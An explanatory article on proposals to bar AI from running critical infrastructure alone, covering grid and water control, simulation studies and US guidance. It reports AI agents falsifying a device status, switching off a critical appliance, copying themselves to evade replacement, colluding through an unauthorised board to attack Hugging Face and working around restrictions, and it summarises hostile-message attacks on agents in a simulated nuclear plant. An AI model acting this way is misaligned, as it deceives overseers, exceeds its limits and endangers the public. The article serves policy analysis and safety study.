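# Proposals to bar AI from operating critical infrastructure on its own

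## How critical infrastructure is controlled today

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water and telecommunications. Legislators, security agencies and some AI developers have proposed rules to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from running these systems without human approval. Few of the rules amount to a ban. Some advise operators, the organisations that run the infrastructure, to keep a person involved. Others require a written risk policy, and the stricter bills have tended to be weakened or to stall. Operators have relied on automatic control for decades, so the effect of any such rule depends on how that control works and how much of it already runs without human involvement.

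The US government divides the country's critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Seven are utilities and networks: energy, water and sewage, dams, nuclear sites and materials, transport, communications, and information technology. Four are industries: chemicals, critical manufacturing, defence suppliers, and food and farming. The other five are finance, health care, the emergency services, government buildings and commercial premises. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still put the number at 16 in March 2026 and identified the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as national coordinator. Private companies own much of this infrastructure.

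All 16 sectors use operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or change physical processes, as opposed to the office systems that handle email and payroll. In a September 2023 guide to securing OT, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how the two differ. Office staff can reboot a malfunctioning computer, but plant staff often cannot, because the plant's process runs continuously and engineers may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office machines.

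Failures can spread from one sector to another. In an example from NIST, a fault in a microwave communications network leaves a power grid's control system unable to monitor the grid, and a large generating unit goes offline. The resulting imbalance causes cascading blackouts that affect water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

### From the pump to head office

Suppose a water-treatment plant pumps clean water into a town's mains. Engineers often describe such a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the corporate network at levels 4 and 5. This account of the levels follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies.

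Level 0 consists of the sensors and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, in this case the water pressure just after the pump. An actuator, such as the pump's motor or a valve, changes the process.

Level 1 holds the local controllers, most commonly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers. If the target pressure in the main, called the setpoint, is 5 bar and the sensor reads 4.8 bar, the PLC calculates an error of 0.2 bar and uses a control algorithm to turn it into a new motor speed. The pressure rises, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. A common algorithm is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds together corrections for the present error, the error that has built up over time and how fast the error is changing. These loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers can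 also nest them, so that a slower loop controlling the level of a storage tank supplies the setpoint for the faster pressure loop.

Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the measured result feeds back into the next correction. An open loop follows established settings without that feedback, and in manual mode people control the process entirely. For questions about AI, the important feature of closed-loop operation is that a system's outputs change the physical process directly, without a person approving each one. NIST describes the smaller installations that a PLC runs alone as providing "closed-loop control with minimal human involvement".

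People first become involved at level 2, local supervision. A control-room operator (here a person, not the organisation) uses a human-machine interface, a screen that shows pressures, levels and alarms and accepts new setpoints. The screen is connected to one of two kinds of system. A distributed control system coordinates the many controllers on a single site, such as the treatment works. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does the same for equipment scattered over a wide area, such as the pumping stations and reservoirs around the town. A SCADA server polls each remote site at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples, and sends out new setpoints as needed. The operator can set a given task to run automatically or to wait for a command. Many field devices are also programmed to act without instructions from the control centre, so pumps can keep running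 if the radio link to their station fails.

Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings that maintenance staff can search for signs that a pump is wearing out. Levels 4 and 5 are the head office and its business networks, where staff handle budgets, purchasing and billing. NIST advises operators to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can connect to each other. A computer at head office then has no direct path to the PLC at the pump. For stronger separation, an operator can install a one-way gateway, which lets readings out of the plant and nothing back in.

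Some sites have a safety instrumented system in addition to their ordinary controls. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold that engineers set in advance. It is often independent of the main control system, so that a fault in one does not disable the other. These systems are more typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants than of waterworks, although a waterworks that stores chlorine gas in bulk could use one to shut off the gas supply when a detector finds a leak.

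Operators also need a way to fall back to manual operation or simpler automatic control when part of the system fails. NIST recommends designing systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which people do more, and then to fully manual operation. For AI, the fallback would usually be the conventional controls that preceded it.

### Who or what acts on a power grid, and how fast

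A power grid is harder to run than a water system because it must match supply to demand almost instantly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares a grid to a water utility in which generators are pumps, customers draw from a shared tank, and the water level in the tank is the grid's frequency. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Several layers of control, each slower than the last, keep it near the North American target of 60 hertz (cycles per second).

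| What acts | How quickly | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Milliseconds to seconds | Disconnect faulty equipment, or cut off some customers in an emergency |
| Generator governors | Milliseconds to seconds | Raise or lower a generator's power as frequency moves |
| Automatic generation control | A signal every 2 to 4 seconds | Brings frequency back to its target |
| Economic dispatch | About every 5 minutes | Sets each generator's output at the lowest total cost |
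| Control-room operators | Minutes to hours | Adjust output, call up reserves, deal with the unexpected |

Protective relays are the fastest. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency, and when the reading matches a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to open. Engineers who rate circuit breakers usually allow the relay half a cycle, about eight milliseconds at 60 hertz, and the fastest designs need only a few milliseconds. When frequency falls, other relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second to save the rest of the grid. Planners choose these blocks in advance.

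Governors work on each generator much as cruise control works in a car. They respond to the local frequency without an outside signal, and NERC says they act within "milliseconds to seconds", much faster than a control-room operator can act. At a typical setting, known as 5% droop, a governor uses the generator's full capability to counter a frequency error of 5%, or 3 hertz. If the response is proportional, an error of 0.03 hertz calls for about 1% of capability. Governors are used regularly because a generator fails somewhere on a large grid every day. In one such failure in the western United States and Canada, frequency reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the generator was lost. Governors, and motors that draw less power as they slow down, had to stop the fall in that time.

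What governors cannot do is bring frequency back to 60 hertz. That falls to automatic generation control (AGC), a central program that sends raise or lower signals to selected generators every 2 to 4 seconds, according to IEEE's *Automatic generation control*. Each area of the grid has a balancing authority, the body responsible for matching supply with demand there, and AGC works from a single number for that area, the area control error. Leaving aside small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

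ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The first bracket compares the power crossing the area's borders with the power its traders agreed to buy or sell. The second adds the area's share of responsibility for supporting frequency. B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that reflects how strongly the area's generators and customers respond when frequency changes.

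In NERC's example, an area has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz and B is −50. The border term is −10 and the frequency term is −5, so the error is −10 − (−5), or −5 megawatts. The area should be generating 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole has slightly too much power. A person could do this sum, but the balancing authority has to repeat it at least every six seconds, all day. Generators take longer to change their output than the signals take to arrive, so NERC measures this stage of control in minutes.

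Every few minutes, a different program, called economic dispatch, finds the cheapest combination of outputs from the running generators that meets expected demand within the limits of the transmission lines. According to the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, does this every five minutes and sends each generator a target for the next interval. A slower calculation determines which power stations should be running in each hour.

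Control-room operators watch the area control error, make manual adjustments when AGC is not enough, and put reserves in place for the next failure over periods of ten minutes to several hours. This pace gives people time to weigh considerations that the automatic settings don't cover, and ERCOT has found a role for machine learning in this work. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as decision support software that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations and leaves the decision with them.

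### Rules, learned models and agents

The pressure loop, the governor and the AGC formula are all examples of conventional automatic control, in which the controller follows rules or equations that engineers wrote explicitly. Ladder logic, a way of programming PLCs that resembles a wiring diagram with one rule on each rung, is another example. An engineer who knows the reading and the settings can work out on paper what the controller will do next.

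A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. The waterworks could train one on several years of records from its historian to forecast tomorrow's demand. Engineers would choose the data and test the results, but nobody would write a rule for how, say, a hot Saturday affects the flow at six in the evening. Developers of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, usually also build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

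An AI agent is software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to cut the plant's electricity bill might look up tariffs, compare the efficiency of the pumps, move some pumping to the night, change the setpoints and then check whether the bill fell, without an engineer having listed those steps.

Operational technology already uses learned models, mostly in modest roles. CISA places predictive models at levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model and language models typically in the business networks above. Most of the predictive models monitor equipment for early signs of failure and alert a person. However, some modern programmable logic controllers run small pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as balancing loads and holding a known safe state.

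How software came by its behaviour is a separate matter from what its output is connected to. A twenty-year-old PLC can run a pump in closed loop with no learning in it anywhere, while a very large neural network may do nothing except print a forecast for the control room. If an engineer connects that forecast to the pump's setpoint, the same model is in closed-loop operation. (Legal definitions of AI vary, and need not divide conventional from learned software in the same place.)

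People oversee automated control systems in several ways. Under prior approval, a person must accept each proposed action before the system carries it out. Under live supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under periodic review, a person checks the system's past actions at intervals.

Much of the control of critical infrastructure already runs without a person approving each action, and most of it uses no learned model. NIST regards human oversight and control as essential in most safety-critical operations, but accepts that people may be unable to respond as fast as some processes require, and that automatic controllers may then be necessary. Operators generally have people choose the setpoints, droop settings and thresholds in advance and then monitor the system. A protective relay finishes operating before a control-room operator could read the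 alarm. Automatic generation control sends a signal every 2 to 4 seconds, or 21,600 to 43,200 times a day, without a person approving each one.

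## The argument for a bar, and the objections to it

Supporters of a bar rarely set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from legislators, campaigners and security researchers, it has six steps:

1. Infrastructure failures spread quickly, and some of the harm is permanent.
2. Learned models fail unpredictably in conditions unlike their training.
3. When many operators use the same model, one flaw can cause failures everywhere at once.
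4. Connecting AI to controls gives attackers a new route to them.
5. An AI system with aims of its own would gain leverage from authority over power, water or communications.
6. Reserving control to people reduces these risks at an acceptable cost.

A legislator could agree that every danger on this list is real and still oppose a bar, if it would do little to prevent them or its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

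### How fast a grid can fail

Few people dispute that infrastructure failures spread quickly or that some of the harm is permanent. Mittelsteadt's *Critical Risks* (2024), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives the example of the ice storms that hit the Texas grid in February 2021. The official estimate was 246 deaths, and some unofficial counts were four times as high. *SB 833* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a state bill on human oversight of AI, quotes the campaign group Oakland Privacy's argument that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure".

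The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and its first caused by excess voltage. ENTSO-E, Europe's association of electricity transmission operators, convened 49 experts from grid companies and regulators for the official account, the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises voltage. Operators can lower voltage by having generators absorb some reactive power or by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

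Voltage in Spain had been unsteady since about 10:30 that morning. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces a second later. Generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and caused more of them to disconnect. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first large loss, according to the industry site Digital Substation. Portugal did not fully restore its transmission grid until 00:22 the next morning, and Spain not until 04:00, Power Peak Digest reported.

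None of the causes ENTSO-E lists involves a learned model, and the chair of its board said nothing pointed to a cyber-attack, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun. Conventional systems therefore already carry the risk of a fast cascade. Some of the automatic equipment made this one worse. Many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Automatic load shedding, the emergency disconnection of customers, activated but could not stop a collapse that began with excess voltage. That morning, the grid had passed the standard security test of whether it could survive the loss of any single component.

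Manual control did no better. Spanish operators switch shunt reactors by hand, so Spain had in effect reserved this decision for people. The operators had disconnected some reactors earlier in the day, when voltage dipped during a series of oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest.

A supporter of a bar can answer that the remedy needs no AI, because a relay that connects a reactor whenever voltage passes a threshold is conventional automatic control. The Electric Power Research Institute found that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such devices, which reduced the grid's ability to respond quickly. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's experts want a detailed study of automatic activation. So although the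 blackout is strong evidence against putting a person into every fast decision, it is hardly evidence against a rule that covers only learned models.

### Learned controllers on simulated grids and plants

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues against learned models in general terms, saying that automated decision systems can fail to account for the complexity of real-world variables and that people often cannot follow how the systems reach their conclusions. Researchers have since put such systems in charge of simulated infrastructure. On average, the systems performed better than the committee's warning would suggest, though some individual failures were strange.

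Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network by trial and error to relieve overloaded power lines by changing how equipment was connected inside substations. They used a small simulated grid with 14 substations. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions with 100 possible endpoints, on the network's choices. In 100 test episodes of up to three weeks each, the grid lasted to the end 3 times with no control actions, 37 times under the neural network and 59 times under the tree. An engineer can read the tree, so a learned controller need not be opaque.

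But in one closely examined episode, every controller failed at about the same time. In another, the tree kept the grid running but briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. The test episodes were new to the controllers, but they came from the same simulated grid as the training episodes. They therefore did not test the controllers on unfamiliar kinds of situations, which are what most worry supporters of a bar.

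Researchers have tested language models on harder problems. Engineers who simulate a grid solve equations for the voltage and power flow at every point. Sometimes the software finds no solution, which may mean that the real grid's voltage would collapse. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 46 such cases on each of two simulated grids. The models could adjust generators' voltage settings, switch shunt devices and change transformer settings, one small step at a time. On the grid with 89 connection points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.6% of the cases when it had to list its moves in advance, and all 46 when it could try moves in a simulator and see the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 47.8% to 100%. DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest, reached 63% with the same tools but fell to 15.2% when the researchers split the work between three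 roles, apparently because it often failed to deliver an answer in the required format.

Solving all 46 cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the cases were a random sample, a model that fails 6% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in 17. A case also counted as solved even if voltages ended up outside their normal range, and uncontrolled voltage was the problem in Spain. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 92.5 seconds per case, nearly three times as long as the Iberian collapse, so it might have helped during the two unsteady hours beforehand but not once the cascade had begun.

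*WaterAdmin* (2026), a paper on community water networks, recommends using language models to forecast demand and set targets, and specialised optimisation software to command the pumps and valves. Delay is one reason for this recommendation.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language models issue commands to a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. The agents could not override the plant's 11 independent safety functions, some of which can shut it down. With no agent, the plant stopped 18 times across 20 fault scenarios, such as a failed pump or a leaking vessel. In the larger of two series of tests, it stopped between five and eight times with three of the four models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, it stopped 13 times when the model acted unchecked and 15 times when a second call to the same model reviewed each proposal. Adding fixed-rule checks reduced that to seven,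 but the same checks made little difference to one of the larger models and slightly worsened the results of another.

In one run, the agent lowered the target liquid level in a leaking vessel, which drew off even more liquid. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes without an agent. Vyas and Mercangöz also stopped the simulated clock while the models worked, which took more than five minutes per decision in some set-ups. They compared the agents with a plant that nobody was operating, so we cannot judge from their results whether a language model would do better than a trained person.

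*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes a much smaller-scale test, in which nine language models handled power cuts in a simulated home over 810 runs. With their original instructions, the two best models repaired about 95% of the faults and the worst repaired 20%. When GPT-5-mini could not revive a television's smart plug, it sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then used that status as confirmation that the plug worked. Another model switched off a fridge that the researchers had labelled as critical. After an automatic method was used to improve the instructions, one of the two best models saved more battery power but met only 62% of critical demand, down from 84%.

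The television plug itself matters little, but people in a waterworks or a grid control room rely on status readings to decide what to do next, so an agent that falsifies one has disabled part of its own supervision. A worn-out sensor can also give a false reading, but engineers know to look for that. These experiments support the fear of unexpected errors more strongly than they support the more specific claim about unfamiliar conditions, which none of them tests separately. The agents also did a good deal of competent work in the same experiments.

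### Shared flaws and new routes for attackers

A single faulty controller is a local problem, but Mittelsteadt points out that when developers adapt one general-purpose model for many uses, its weaknesses can pass into each version. Learned software also has weaknesses that other software does not. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, and fixing a flaw may mean repeating part of an expensive training process.

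*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models stand up to hostile messages. In a simulated nuclear control room, five agents, all running on the same model, had to preserve six safety functions. The researchers replayed 149 attacks, each a series of up to ten messages, against four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks caused the plant to lose a safety function. Adding safeguards did not reliably help, since the same ones could lower the attacks' success rate against one model and raise it against another.

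The experiment gives some evidence on whether different models would fail simultaneously. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one of the four models, and none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as nearly disjoint, but the result is roughly what chance would produce. If the models failed independently at those rates, about 55 attacks would beat at least one of them and practically none would beat all four. The result still suggests that a region whose operators used several different models would be less exposed to any one attack. The fear of simultaneous failure depends on whether an attack that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, which the experiment could not show because it ran each attack once per model.

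Systems without AI can also share flaws. In Spain, wind and solar plants across the country ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and many small solar installations tripped when voltage rose. Regulators could reduce the risk from a shared AI model without barring AI, by requiring operators to use a variety of models or by limiting how much capacity one supplier's software may control.

Attackers have already compromised critical infrastructure that AI did not run. Mittelsteadt cites an attack in May 2023 that compromised 22 Danish grid operators, and a Chinese state-sponsored operation, which the FBI disclosed in January 2024, to plant malware in American water, transport and energy facilities. He doubts whether AI systems are, or will be, less secure than older technology, and asks whether security rules for all technology might work better than special rules for AI.

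The best answer to him is that a language model can be attacked through more kinds of input. A conventional controller acts on readings and commands in a fixed format, while an agent that reads maintenance notes, suppliers' advice and emails can be misled by any of them. However, Lee and colleagues did not test human staff against the same attacks, and people fall for false messages too. Their simulator was also simplified and text-based, so its failure rates are no guide to those of a real nuclear plant.

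### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The more modest version of the worry about AI systems with aims of their own is that a system will pursue the goal it was given in a way that nobody wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored more points by circling in a harbour, colliding with other boats and catching fire, than it could by winning the race. The committee argues that this kind of misalignment could be catastrophic in a system that runs infrastructure. A grid agent told to reduce the number of recorded faults might similarly alter the records.

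In the dramatic version of the argument, an AI system resists correction, and its control of infrastructure gives it leverage. People who depend on it for electricity would hesitate to switch it off, and it could cut the communications they needed to organise a response. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in 2026 that AI systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention, and he listed controlling transport systems among the things AI is beginning to do. The committee cites laboratory tests in which models tried to get round oversight, including one that copied itself onto the computer intended for its replacement. It adds that experts disagree considerably about how serious the risk is, partly because there is so little evidence.

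More evidence had emerged by the end of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the data systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

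These incidents show that agents with a narrow task will sometimes cross a boundary to complete it, and that large numbers of them can do so together. They are much weaker evidence that agents would seek leverage over people, since these agents were pursuing test scores. The targets were also websites and computer systems. An agent that tried the same thing on a pump or a relay would face different equipment and, in some plants, an independent safety system. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all 46 grid cases, was also one of the models in the attack, so skill at a task evidently doesn't ensure that a model will stay within its limits.

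### The break-in objection

A rule that forbids operators to hand control to AI binds only the operators, so it does not restrain criminals or misbehaving agents that break in. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not delegated anything to them. The Danish attackers did not need an operator's permission either, nor did the group that attacked the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line, in 2021. That group locked the company's billing system, which a law on the control of physical equipment would probably not cover, and drivers were soon queuing for petrol.

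This objection is correct, and it refutes any claim that a bar would keep infrastructure safe from hostile AI. A bar would still have the smaller benefit of making attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect. If an operator connects an AI agent to its controls, anyone who takes over or misleads that agent can use its permissions. Without the connection, an intruder has to get through the firewalls and one-way gateways between the office network and the plant. And if no AI system may send commands to a pump, any such command is a reason for alarm, whereas a harmful command from an authorised agent may look like all its others.

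But this benefit depends on having no connection between the agent and the controller, and many proposals would keep one. Under prior approval, an agent's proposed action can reach the controller as soon as a person accepts it. If the approval step is only a button in the same software, an intruder who controls that software may be able to bypass it. Such a bar protects against an agent's mistakes much better than against a break-in.

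Protection against intruders has to come mostly from ordinary security work, manual fallbacks, and perhaps powers over AI developers, rather than from a bar. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to the Hugging Face attack by proposing to require that developers be able to shut a model down immediately. This requirement would apply whether or not anyone had given the model authority over infrastructure.

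### What it costs to refuse a safer controller

Senator McNerney, who is behind the Californian bill, wants AI to "remain a tool controlled by humans". Oakland Privacy, which supports him, argues that oversight is a small expense compared with a disaster. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the industry groups that opposed the bill objected mainly to its rules on reporting incidents, which McNerney agreed to remove. The stronger objection, from engineering, is that if a learned controller would prevent more failures than it causes, barring it would expose people to more failures. The deaths in Texas show how much harm a power failure can do in winter.

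The simulations partly support this objection, because learned controllers kept both the acetone plant and the small grid running in many cases where inaction did not. The safety benefit is clearer for the grid, however. The acetone plant usually stops because a safety function has shut it down, so an agent that prevents the stop saves money and output more clearly than lives. A power grid has no comparable safe state, because a shutdown itself harms the hospitals and homes that depend on it.

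Both experiments also compared the learned controller with doing nothing. Under a bar, trained staff would run the infrastructure with improved conventional automation, such as the automatic switching that Spain lacked. Refusing AI would therefore sacrifice only any advantage the learned controller has over that alternative. These simulations don't measure that advantage, and measurements from systems already in service are a better guide.

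A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a learned controller prevents *n* ordinary failures a year, each doing harm *h*, and brings with it a yearly probability *q* of a widespread failure doing harm *H*. On average, a bar prevents more harm than it causes only if

*q* × *H* > *n* × *h*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller would prevent ten local outages a year and that a widespread failure would be 1,000 times as harmful as one of them. The benefit and the expected harm are equal when *q* is 1% a year. Experiments with 20 or 100 scenarios can give a rough idea of *n*, at least for the simulated plant. They provide almost no evidence about whether *q* is 1% or a hundredth of that, because widespread failures are rare and may depend on an attack or a flaw that nobody has thought of.

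Much therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof. Supporters of a bar would keep AI from operating alone until someone shows that *q* is small, and one reason to do so is that some of the harm would be permanent. Opponents can reply that *n* × *h* is lost every year, and that an operator who never lets a learned controller act will learn little about how it fails. A trial on a few pumps, with the old controls ready to take over, would satisfy some people on both sides, though it would reveal more about ordinary faults than about widespread ones.

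The calculation also depends on the people who keep control catching the errors that matter. That is doubtful when a person has seconds to judge a proposal, or has approved a thousand good ones in a row. McNerney accepted an exception that would let a state agency review the system's actions periodically, instead of requiring prior approval, where such approval would be "substantially disruptive". The exception makes the rule less burdensome, but the processes most likely to qualify are the fast ones, where a periodic review would come long after the damage.

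## Government guidance and developers' rules

Since 2024, US agencies and their foreign partners have issued several documents on AI in critical infrastructure. All are voluntary, and none bans AI from running equipment by itself. The security agencies' wording has become firmer. In 2024 they asked for "appropriate" human involvement, and in 2026 they advised organisations to give AI agents only low-risk work. NIST has been preparing guidance to help operators deploy agents with more confidence. AI developers set separate rules for their customers, which are binding because customers accept them as part of a contract.

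### The two Homeland Security documents

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, published safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024, acting on an AI executive order that President Joe Biden had signed six months earlier. CISA led the work, starting from risk assessments that the federal agencies responsible for the 16 sectors had completed that January, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

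Those agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. Operators had mostly adopted it for work they had already partly automated, and less for forecasting, optimisation and simulation, where the results are less certain or the logic is more complex. The agencies expected AI to reach more complex operations later. In early 2024, AI that ran a plant by itself was therefore mainly a future possibility.

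CISA sorted the risks into three classes: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. *Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, an article by Reed for IBM, lists autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability as the common failures in the last class. A brittle system works only in familiar conditions, and an inscrutable one reaches its results in ways people cannot follow. Supporters of a bar say learned models are both brittle and inscrutable.

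Including autonomy on a list of failures makes sense mainly when a system has more freedom to act than its task requires or its designers intended, because buyers often want autonomy. A protective relay, for example, would be useless without it. The guidelines set no general limit on autonomy. The sector agencies' proposed remedies included human oversight of automated processes, checks on data and models, and internal policies on AI use.

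The rest of the advice follows four functions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. An operator would make someone responsible for AI risk, list its current and planned uses of AI, test each for errors and weaknesses, and apply controls. A waterworks that did all this would have a good record of what its AI could do wrong, but it would still have to decide for itself whether to let the AI change a setpoint.

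DHS published its second document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, on 14 November 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, DHS wrote it with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee whose members included people from civil society and the chief executives of leading technology and infrastructure companies. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* says the board had concluded that organisations at every stage of supplying and using AI needed clear guidance.

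The framework keeps the three classes of risk and divides the advice among five groups. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, summarised what DHS asked of each:

| Group | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Look for vulnerabilities; plan backups with customers whose services are critical |
| AI developers | Identify capabilities, including autonomous activity, that could affect infrastructure; test reliability in a wide range of conditions |
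| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people appropriately involved in consequential decisions; tell the public how they use AI |
| Civil society | Help to develop standards and educate the public |
| Public sector | Fund responsible uses of AI; avoid discriminatory ones |

The framework's advice to operators comes closest to a limit on autonomous control. Operators should "incorporate appropriate human involvement" when making or informing consequential decisions that could harm critical infrastructure. The word "informing" extends the advice to software that only makes recommendations. The other terms are open to interpretation. A consequential decision might be any change to a pump's setpoint, or only a decision to shut down the plant. Involvement might mean prior approval, live supervision or periodic review. A company that let AI run a pumping station while an engineer read the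 logs once a month could argue that it was following the framework.

The framework is voluntary and does not ban autonomous control. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the work and had helped keep the guidelines practical. He also said that all 23 members of the board supported the practices, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The board would probably have found it harder to agree unanimously on a stricter rule about human approval, because some members ran companies that would have had to follow it.

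Mayorkas hoped that the board would outlast the change of president and predicted that the framework "will endure". Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Reuters reported that the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees in a letter of the same date. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March, including the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which federal agencies and infrastructure companies had worked together.

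The notice abolished the board but did not mention the framework, so the framework was not withdrawn. But Mayorkas had been relying on the board's members to adopt the practices and persuade other companies to do the same. DHS had also meant to keep revising the text. Five days after publication, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described it as a "living document" (WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024)). Morrison Foerster thought that companies might turn the recommendations into an industry standard even without the government's help. That remains possible, but the board, which had the clearest interest in making it happen, no longer exists.

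### The joint guidance on operational technology

The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025 deals much more directly with AI that acts on physical equipment. BP, Cisco and several industrial security companies contributed to it. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, although it also classes ladder logic as a kind of AI. Its main recommendations vary a good deal in force:

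| Subject | The agencies' wording |
|---|---|
| Language models making safety decisions | "almost certainly should not" |
| AI controlling equipment without a person in the loop | "limit" |
| AI that directly influences control | "use caution" |
| Sending data out of the plant without giving AI a standing connection back in | "encourage", "prefer" |
| A way back to conventional automation or manual control | "ensure" |

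The agencies object to language models on grounds of reliability. A model can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer, and a control-room operator who believes it may damage equipment or endanger people. This is the document's firmest statement, though it appears in a table of risks and not among the recommendations.

The advice is also narrower than it first appears, because the agencies use "safety" to mean protecting people and property from the physical process itself. A waterworks that detects chlorine in the air plainly faces a safety decision about whether to shut off the gas. Choosing which pump to run overnight, when electricity is cheap, usually isn't a safety decision. Many decisions are harder to classify. On the morning of the 2025 blackout in Spain, connecting a shunt reactor was a routine adjustment, but by 12:32 it might have helped to prevent the grid's collapse.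 An operator who wanted to follow the advice would have to work out in advance which decisions could become safety decisions, and under what conditions.

The agencies warn about "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) but do not rule out every learned model. In the same document, they mention without objection the small pre-trained models that some programmable logic controllers use to hold a known safe state. They may treat the two differently because a small model with a fixed task and a few numerical inputs is easier to test than a language model that can produce almost any text.

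The call to limit active control without a person in the loop applies to all kinds of AI. The agencies give two reasons, safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). They are concerned that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control. Waiting for a person adds to the delay, so in practice the advice leaves conventional equipment in charge of fast processes.

For slower processes, the agencies distinguish AI that recommends from AI that acts. Operators can put recommendations through the procedure they already use to approve changes to the plant. The agencies warn that when AI acts, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the plant to create points at which a person can intervene.

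A waterworks might, for example, let an AI system vary the pressure in the main between 4.5 and 5.5 bar, and return control to a person if either the AI's own sensor or a second one reads outside that range. This is closer to live supervision than to prior approval. The person does not see each change, and the protection depends on the limits being sensible. The arrangement also resembles how operators already supervise conventional automation.

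### One-way data and a way back

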